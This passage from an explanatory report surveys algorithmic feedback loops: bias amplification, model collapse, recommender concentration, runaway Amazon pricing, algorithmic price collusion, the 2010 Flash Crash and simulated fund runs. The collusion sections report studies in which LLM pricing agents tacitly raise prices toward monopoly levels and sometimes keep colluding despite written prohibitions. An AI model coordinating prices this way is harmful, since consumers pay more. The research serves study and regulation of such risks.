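People did not amplify the bias in this way. A group who learned from the first participants' answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A further group who worked with those people's answers showed no significant change. Part of the network's influence came from being labeled an AI. When its answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it 33% of the time if they knew it came from an AI, but 17% of the time if they thought it came from a person.

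A bias of 3.1 points in the first group became 15.3 points in the network and 6.3 points in the new participants, so one pass through the loop roughly doubled the bias, a loop gain of about 2. This estimate is very rough, because the confidence interval for the first group's bias runs from about 1 to 6 points, which alone would allow a gain from about 1 to 6. Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so we don't know whether a second pass would double the bias again.

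The second experiment used a simpler task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced participants about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may be less able to guard against a biased system because they underestimate its effect on them.

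A third experiment, with 100 participants, used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these pictures, and then chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. The share did not rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

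These effects are moderate, and nobody tested how long they last. In the face experiment, people's initial bias disappeared when they practised without the network, so the learned bias might also fade once people stop using the system. Daily use gives the bias less chance to fade.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

Generative models, which produce text or images, can form a feedback loop even if nobody's judgement changes. People publish the models' output on the web, and developers collect web pages to train the next models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by models pollute the training set of the next generation. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, and in late collapse its output bears little resemblance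 to the original data and often varies much less.

Rare cases disappear because every training set is finite. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of these sentences contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn the phrase, and later models cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple version of this process, where every model learns only from the previous one's output, all variety eventually disappears. Models add further errors when they are too simple for the data or when training fits them imperfectly.

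They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from Wikipedia. Each later generation of the model trained on text generated by the previous one. Without any original data, performance got worse over the generations. The models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also produced some strange text it would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

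Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not normally throw away old data. They trained a series of small language models on short stories. Test error rose with every round when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Having more data did not fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the old data with a growing amount of synthetic data.

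Their mathematical explanation uses a series of simple linear models. Each round adds some random error, and the total depends on how much weight the newest data get. If we set the error from the first round to 1, the totals are roughly:

| Training data in round *i* | Error added in round *i* | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of the latest model's output | 1 | 100 |
| *i* times as much of the latest model's output | 1/*i* | 5.2 |
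| The original data and every model's output so far | 1/*i*² | 1.6 |

In the last row, the newest output makes up only 1/*i* of the training data, so its random errors move the model only 1/*i* as far and add 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum of these additions never exceeds about 1.64 over any number of rounds, while the other two totals grow without limit.

The experiments support this result less firmly than the mathematics does. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the short stories used as real data, so the study did not test whether text loses human variety. For models that generate pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

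Synthetic data can do harm even when the error stays limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only endlessly growing error as collapse, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

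Keeping old human data is the easier remedy, but old data contain no new events or expressions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes this remedy from adding new real data in every round. Other researchers found that adding new data also prevents collapse, but developers then have to tell human text from synthetic text, which gets harder as models generate more of the web.

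Most of this research studies a single chain in which each model learns from the one before. In practice, many companies' models learn from web data that includes each other's output, which creates a hidden feedback loop. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) treats this loop like an epidemic, in which contaminated data infect models and the models contaminate more data. It claims that all earlier formal analyses cover only single chains, but *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) had already developed a theory of models that learn from each other.

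### How much comes from the algorithm

Researchers disagree about how much recommenders cause concentration and polarisation, and how much they just give people what they already want. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a YouTube study by Cho and colleagues, who found that recommendations can contribute to political polarisation, but mainly through users' own preferences. Barlacchi and colleagues list one large study that found no short-term effect on political attitudes and another that found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. These results can all be true, because a system may change what it shows people without changing what they believe.

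Blame for the growth of song A's lead also can't be split by percentage between the algorithm and the listeners, because the growth needs both a system that favours the leader and listeners who follow it. The algorithm doubled the lead each time because listeners picked only from the recommendations. If half of their picks had been independent and evenly split between the songs, the gain would have been 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the lead would have stopped growing. If only 40% of picks had come from recommendations, the gain would have been 0.8 and the lead would have shrunk.

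A better question is what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm and its users stayed the same. In Mauro and colleagues' simulation, the same New Yorkers produced a collective Gini of 0.70 with MultiVAE and 0.44 with ItemKNN. This is strong evidence that the choice of algorithm matters, at least for simulated people. In another simulation, SpectralCF concentrated demand much more on Amazon than on Last.fm, so the users and items matter too. The case against the algorithm is weaker for polarisation, which neither simulation measured.

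Studies that attribute what people watch to their preferences may still underestimate the algorithm's influence, because they often infer those preferences from viewing histories that already reflect years of recommendations. To separate the algorithm's influence from users' preferences, researchers need records of both what the system showed each user and what the user chose. In July 2025, the European Union published rules on how approved researchers can request data from large platforms, and Mauro and colleagues hope their simulated results will be tested with such data.

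## Pricing algorithms that respond to each other

Feedback loops in recommender systems depend on people's choices, but pricing programs can form a loop even if nobody buys anything, because each program changes its price in response to the other's.

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on developmental biology. The 15 used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

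The new copies came from two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Eisen followed their prices and worked out the rules, which appear in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

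$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The loop gain was above 1, and the prices doubled about every three days. After ten rounds at this rate, profnath's price rises from $1,730,045.91 to about $18.65 million, and bordeebook's reaches about $23.7 million. That matches the peak of $23,698,655.93, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates to April 18, when profnath noticed.

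Each rule made some sense alone. The seller profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and charged more because it would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. But with profnath's rule in place, prices would spiral upward if bordeebook charged over 0.17% more than profnath. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral.

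A price of $23 million is easy to notice, and buyers could still get a used copy for about $35. Customers would probably lose more if the programs settled on a price 20% too high, because that price would look normal.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Economists study this possibility with a repeated pricing game. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a version in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Both firms set their prices at the same time in every period. If firm *i* charges *p*ᵢ, its sales are

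$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 2 represents the quality of each product, and the 0.25 sets how different the products are. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither. A firm's profit is (*p*ᵢ − 1) × *q*ᵢ, which gives these results for one period:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
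| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, since neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. Economists call this the competitive level and any higher price supracompetitive. The second row is what a monopolist who owned both firms would choose. Both firms earn more at these prices than in the first row, but either could earn still more that period if it alone cut its price to about 1.66.

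Repetition can remove the temptation to undercut if the rival responds to a price cut with low prices of its own. A firm that undercuts gains about 0.07 once, but loses about 0.11 in every later period if prices return to the competitive level. Let *δ* be the weight a firm gives to profit one period from now, relative to the same profit today. If the rival retaliated forever, undercutting would not pay as long as *δ* was at least about 0.4. Tacit collusion is the use of such threats to keep prices high without any agreement or communication.

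To measure how far prices have risen, Calvano and colleagues compare average profit per firm, *π̄*, with the competitive profit *π*ᴺ and the monopoly profit *π*ᴹ:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

The index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. If two firms each earn an average profit of 0.32, the index is about 0.85.

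### The Q-learning experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two firms a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. Each program could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it stored both firms' prices from the previous period. It therefore had to evaluate each price in 225 possible situations, a total of 3,375 combinations. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no information about demand, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices.

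A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of settings for how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. The average profit index was between 70% and 90% across these settings, and it was 85% in the setting they studied most closely. In that setting, both programs settled on the same constant price in just over a quarter of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices.

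High prices can also come from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs without memory kept prices high even though they could not retaliate. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested their own programs when retaliation was impossible or worthless. Without memory, the programs earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When *δ* was lowered from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse list of prices. These results are roughly what one would expect if the high prices depended on retaliation.

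They then tested for retaliation directly. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to undercut for a single period and then let it set its own price again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average.

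After one program was forced to make a small price cut, it cut its price further as soon as it regained control. Calvano and colleagues argue that a program that had learned to expect a price war might do this, but a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not.

The index fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, two sellers often colluded tacitly, three rarely did, and four almost never did. In some later experiments, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

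### Long training and new opponents

With settings in the middle of the range, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods per session. That is more than 2,300 years if firms change prices once a day, or about 19 months if they change them every minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue.

A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have to compete with a rival it had not trained against. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews experiments on this problem. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning, the profit index dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues did the same with learning switched off, and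 prices returned to the competitive level on average.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. When Asker and colleagues let short-sighted programs also work out what other prices would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level. But Hansen and colleagues got high prices from simple bandit algorithms that could not retaliate. The number of permitted prices also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that programs with 15 prices to choose from settled 64% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but only 23% of the way with 200 prices in the same range and the same amount of training.

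These findings make it less likely that Q-learning programs of this kind are colluding in real markets, but they don't rule out collusion by programs that learn faster.

### Whether retaliation sustains the prices

An audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is the most direct challenge to the idea of learned punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and then froze the programs' strategies. They first repeated the forced price cut and got the same pattern, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 pairs and prices returning to their previous levels in 98% of pairs.

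They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other program cut its price in 960 pairs, and the average fell from 1.78 to about 1.51, much as it does after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. A seller trying to keep prices high has little reason to retaliate when its rival raises its price, although a program could in principle deter undercutting by responding to any unexpected price with a price war.

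The return to high prices has a simpler explanation as well. These programs remember only one period, so once learning stops, the current pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so every sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, all 225 starting points led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random strategies returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took almost three times as long.

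Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best response to each frozen strategy. A single undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original experiment. However, a firm that knew its rival's entire strategy could have raised its discounted profits by 17.5% on average with a longer plan of price changes. They think the programs keep prices high because they have stopped experimenting and so never find these plans.

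That conclusion seems right for programs that know everything about their rivals, but real sellers lack that knowledge. A firm would have to find the profitable plan by experimenting with live prices. Its first attempts at undercutting would probably lose money, so retaliation could still discourage the firm. The possible gain was also smaller (10.4%) in five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, but five pairs are too few to settle the question.

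The result of another test is harder to reconcile with learned punishment. The researchers matched each program with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then switched permanently to the competitive price. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut this opponent within four periods, triggering the permanent switch.

The audit does not change the finding that prices are high, so customers pay too much whichever explanation is correct. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy. When the researchers paired the frozen programs with new partners, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. A regulator could therefore disrupt this kind of coordination by changing which programs compete with each other, at least until they learn to coordinate again.

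### Language-model agents and the wording of their instructions

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice periods, because they already have general knowledge and can follow written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, with prices and quantities rescaled. In each of 300 periods, an agent received:

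- its production cost and a price ceiling
- both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, with its own sales and profits
- the plans and insights it had written down in the previous period

The agent then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was also a program.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One version added only that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually increases the number of units sold.

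Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to what a monopolist would earn. A few ordinary words about business goals were enough to change the prices. The reminder gave the second group no new information, because agents with the first version also said, when asked, that lower prices usually increase sales.

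One possible reason is that agents given the first version wrote about price wars more often in their notes, mostly to recommend avoiding them. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. In 3,024 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. This is small compared with the monopoly markup of about 0.93, so concern about price wars explains only part of the effect. Prices fell when the implanted sentences were about undercutting, which is evidence that the content of the notes mattered and not just the interruption.

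The prices fit a pattern of retaliation. After one agent cut its price, the other tended to charge less for several periods, though this response faded over time. The researchers also found high prices when they used the much newer GPT-5.2, and when they made demand noisy or unequal between the firms.

Human managers show a similar difference. Fish and colleagues cite work by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills overestimated the profits from undercutting and got into more price wars. If language models keep getting better at reasoning about markets, they may also get better at avoiding competition, but the GPT-5.2 test alone does not establish a trend.

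### Sellers that use different algorithms

The competing firms in these experiments mostly used the same algorithm with the same goal, but real firms differ more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, introduced such differences one at a time, using agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to maximise profit over a long horizon charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap was 10% when one agent had a short horizon, and 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices.

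Patient agents also failed to coordinate with Q-learning programs. Prices were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's strategy was frozen and 8% above when it kept learning. With more sellers of the same type, prices were 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five.

Pairing models of different sizes made almost no difference. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed with one of 14 billion, prices still rose by 21%. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle.

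Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether models from different companies would have the same difficulty. Four firms competed in each market, using small, cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with identical instructions and data. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Eight of the eleven combinations show the main pattern:

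| Models in the market | Average profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
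| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

A low profit index does not always mean low prices. The GPT agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the agents lost customers, and consumers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both lowered their prices at first and mostly stopped changing them after about 30 periods, so markets that opened at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the all-Gemini runs, however, every firm stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

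Prices in these markets seem to have stayed high without much retaliation. After period 30, when a competitor newly undercut an agent, Gemini agents cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. This is closer to the audit's account, in which programs stop testing alternatives, than to one in which credible threats of retaliation keep prices high.

It also made undercutting profitable. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek firms charged an average of 1.79 and had a profit index of 0.87, while the Gemini firms charged 1.85 and had a profit index of 0.59. The Gemini agents kept the market price high, and the DeepSeek firms got most of the benefit.

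Across all of Lee's markets, the profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed-model markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, but the difference was not significant. The market with one of each model was clearly less profitable than the average uniform market. For markets that paired two models, the differences were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Lee describes earlier work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

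Lee's results and those of Keppo and colleagues are compatible. Agents that differed in their goals, information or learning methods had trouble keeping prices high, but changing only the language model's supplier had no consistent effect. Firms that buy pricing tools from different vendors may therefore still charge prices above the competitive level if they give those tools similar instructions and data. The ranking of individual models will probably change within months, and larger models may behave differently from the cheap ones Lee tested.

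### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. According to Lee, they found that in local markets with two competing firms, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

This comparison helps separate coordination from other ways pricing software could raise margins, such as predicting when drivers are willing to pay more. A station should gain from better predictions even if its competitor sets prices by hand, so a gain that appears only when both use software suggests that the interaction between the programs matters. This also fits the laboratory results, since a program that waits for a rival to follow a price increase needs a rival that responds predictably.

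The margins could come from two programs that had learned to retaliate or from two simple rules that match each other's increases, so the margins alone do not show what the software was doing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make the general point that market data record only the prices sellers actually charged. Investigators would need access to the program itself to find out how it would respond to an undercut that never happened.

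Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that prices can rise for all sellers even if only some adopt faster pricing technology. A likely reason is that a seller gains little from a price cut if its rival can match it within minutes. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at other firms. That study is weaker evidence of coordination, because successful firms may be more likely to buy such tools.

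Little comparable evidence exists for language models. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop. Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

### Shared software and independent learning in competition law

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, but a high price alone is not illegal. Two sellers who agree on a price by phone have formed a cartel. If their programs reach the same price by trial and error, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Calvano and colleagues point out that such tacit collusion would escape a policy aimed at explicit agreements. A senior official at the US Department of Justice has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

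Shared pricing software gives authorities more to investigate, because the firms may be passing information to one another through their supplier. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information-sharing as a way to make coordination possible. They argue that their experiment supports this theory, since prices rose much less when one agent had limited data about the other. However, the experiment involved only two sellers and their past prices, which is much simpler than a rental market in which many landlords use one supplier.

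When each firm's program learns independently, investigators could look at the instructions the firm gave it. But in experiments by Fish and colleagues, programs earned near-monopoly profits even though their instructions never mentioned competitors or coordination, so a rule against telling programs to collude would not be enough. Requiring firms to tell their programs not to collude might help more, but the evidence conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, while an external enforcement mechanism did.

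Another option is to hold a firm responsible for its program's effect on prices. Lee's results show that choosing the right firm would be difficult. The Gemini agents did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below them. A rule that penalised the price leader would miss the firms that gained most, and a rule based on gains would penalise firms that had charged slightly less than the leader.

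Making firms publish their algorithms could help authorities, but it could also help competitors coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies not to disclose their pricing algorithms publicly, because regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with rivals. Giving regulators confidential access would avoid this problem and let them run the tests that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose, such as pairing a firm's program with unfamiliar competitors or forcing a price change and recording the response. These tests would need adapting for language-model agents, which can respond differently to the same market history.

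## Trading algorithms in financial markets

Trading programs react to each other within a fraction of a second, whereas the two booksellers' programs on Amazon changed their prices about once a day. When one firm sells shares, the sale lowers the price that every other firm's program uses to choose its next trade. Hundreds of programs can therefore form a hidden feedback loop.

### The selling loop

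The most dangerous loop of this kind makes a falling market fall further:

- A large order or bad news pushes prices down.
- Volatility, the size of recent price swings, rises.
- Many funds have automatic rules that limit their losses or the volatility of their holdings, and these rules now order sales.
- The firms that normally buy from sellers risk bigger losses on whatever they buy, so they buy less or withdraw.
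- With fewer buyers left, the next sale moves the price further, and the steps repeat.

Each rule protects the fund that uses it. A fund that wants its value to move by about $1 million a day can hold $100 million of shares when prices typically move 1% a day. If prices start moving 2% a day, the fund has to sell half its shares.

Suppose that every 1% fall in share prices makes funds sell $2 billion of shares, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.2%. Each fall then causes another that is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times as large. This ratio is the loop gain, and at 0.4 an initial fall of 1% grows to about 1.7%. If so many buyers withdraw that $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.4%, the gain is 0.8 and the same initial fall grows to 5%. At 0.6%, the gain is 1.2 and each round of selling is bigger than the last. The funds' rules are the same in all three cases, but an engineer who tested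 them in a calm market would measure only the gain of 0.4.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. According to preliminary figures from the two US market regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), the S&P 500 index of large companies was down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% a few minutes later. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) put the loss in market value at $1 trillion.

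The crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. One contract was worth roughly $50,000. Much of the timeline below comes from the regulators' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length. The rest comes from two press summaries, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (FOW) and *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010).

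| Eastern time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated programme to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders and others buy at first |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
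| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The selling programme stops |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the drop |

High-frequency traders use very fast programs to buy and sell large numbers of contracts, and they rarely hold many for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 accounts that traded that day, but those 16 made up 29% of the trading volume.

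The seller, which Mother Jones (2010) named as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, had set its programme to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The market had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the three days before the crash. At that pace, the programme would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or more than 2,600 a minute.

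Tying sales to trading volume makes sense if high volume means that many people are willing to buy. But in the 14 seconds before the pause, much of the volume came from fast firms trading the same contracts back and forth. They traded 27,000 contracts and added only 200 to their own holdings. Because the programme aimed to sell 9% of volume, their trading would have led it to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts over the next minute.

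The pause stopped the fall in prices, even though the programme kept selling until 2:51. When trading resumed, it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold during the whole fall. Prices rose because buyers had returned.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many continued to fall while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once the price drops to a chosen level but don't guarantee that the shares will sell at that price.

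### The dispute over the cause

Many people in the industry did not accept the official account, which put most weight on the selling programme. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that traders were unconvinced and suggested that the rapid trading among fast firms might be a distraction from the real cause. The order made up only about 1.5% of the E-mini contracts traded that day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the official report differently, saying in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

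Many investors blamed the fast firms for the crash on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by comparing, second by second, how these firms managed their holdings that day and on the three previous days. They found no significant change while prices were falling, and their charts of the firms' holdings look similar on all four days.

On the earlier days, the fast firms had bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it did not move. Slower market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, did the opposite. Fast firms speed up a price movement by a few milliseconds when they trade in its direction. In a calm market, these small upward and downward pushes cancel out. On 6 May nearly all of them were downward, and the paper concludes that the firms worsened the crash but did not cause it.

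In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. His orders may have worsened the shortage of buyers, but they don't explain why the market was so sensitive to such a shortage.

The programme's rule, the fast firms' habits and the thin market each strengthened the feedback loop, which suggests that looking for a single cause is a mistake. The recovery shows that the market could absorb the rest of the order once buyers came back. Researchers are unlikely to settle the question with better evidence, because Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of individual accounts, and the CFTC shut off academic access to them after the first version of the paper appeared.

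### A game about withdrawing money

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put programs that learn or reason into a standard model of a run on an investment fund to find out how they would behave in a panic.

Each of 50 investors owns one share. Thirty of them decide at the same time whether to redeem it, which pays 1 immediately, or to stay until the fund's investments pay out. The other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out early, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

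$$\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where *θ* is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and only 0.79 if all 29 others do. "Everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the second is a coordination failure, because everyone gets 1 instead of 1.2. Below a strength of 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.77, staying is.

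### Why Q-learning investors ran

Anand and colleagues first used 30 Q-learning agents. Over 500,000 rounds, each agent learned how much redeeming and staying invested paid at different strengths. Without communicating, they all redeemed when the strength was below about 0.56 and stayed invested when it was higher. An investor who expected every other investor to decide by coin toss would switch at the same point.

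The researchers then changed only the investment's payout, from a steady return of 2*θ* to a return of 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning agents redeemed far too often, even at strengths as high as about 0.85, where staying was clearly better.

To see why, suppose the strength is 0.8 and everyone stays. Each round, an agent then has an 80% chance of receiving 2 and a 20% chance of receiving 0, averaging 1.6. At the experiment's learning rate, each round that pays 0 lowers the agent's estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%. Five such rounds in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance of this in any given five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but training has many rounds, and a longer run in which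 most rounds pay 0 can have the same effect.

Once an agent underestimates the payoff from staying invested, it redeems, so it almost never collects the payoffs that would correct its estimate. A hiring platform makes the same error when it stops showing a good candidate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which got burned once and then avoided cold stoves too. Here the error also spreads, because each redemption reduces what the remaining investors get and lowers their estimates.

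Two further tests support this explanation. When a failed investment still paid 0.75 and the average return was unchanged, the point at which the agents switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 20 percentage points. When the agents learned more slowly, the run came later or not at all within the training period. Anand and colleagues expect agents that kept experimenting forever to form more accurate estimates, but consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money.

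The specific bias may not carry over to real trading programs. A program trained on ten calm years has too few failures in its training data, rather than too many, and may stay invested when it should exit. More generally, agents with the same learning rule and similar training experience can develop the same error and act on it at the same time.

### Why language-model investors disagreed

Anand and colleagues ran the same game with 30 copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose reasoning text researchers can read. They gave every copy identical instructions and set the model to answer with as little randomness as possible. All the copies redeemed when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong, but when it was in between, some redeemed and others stayed.

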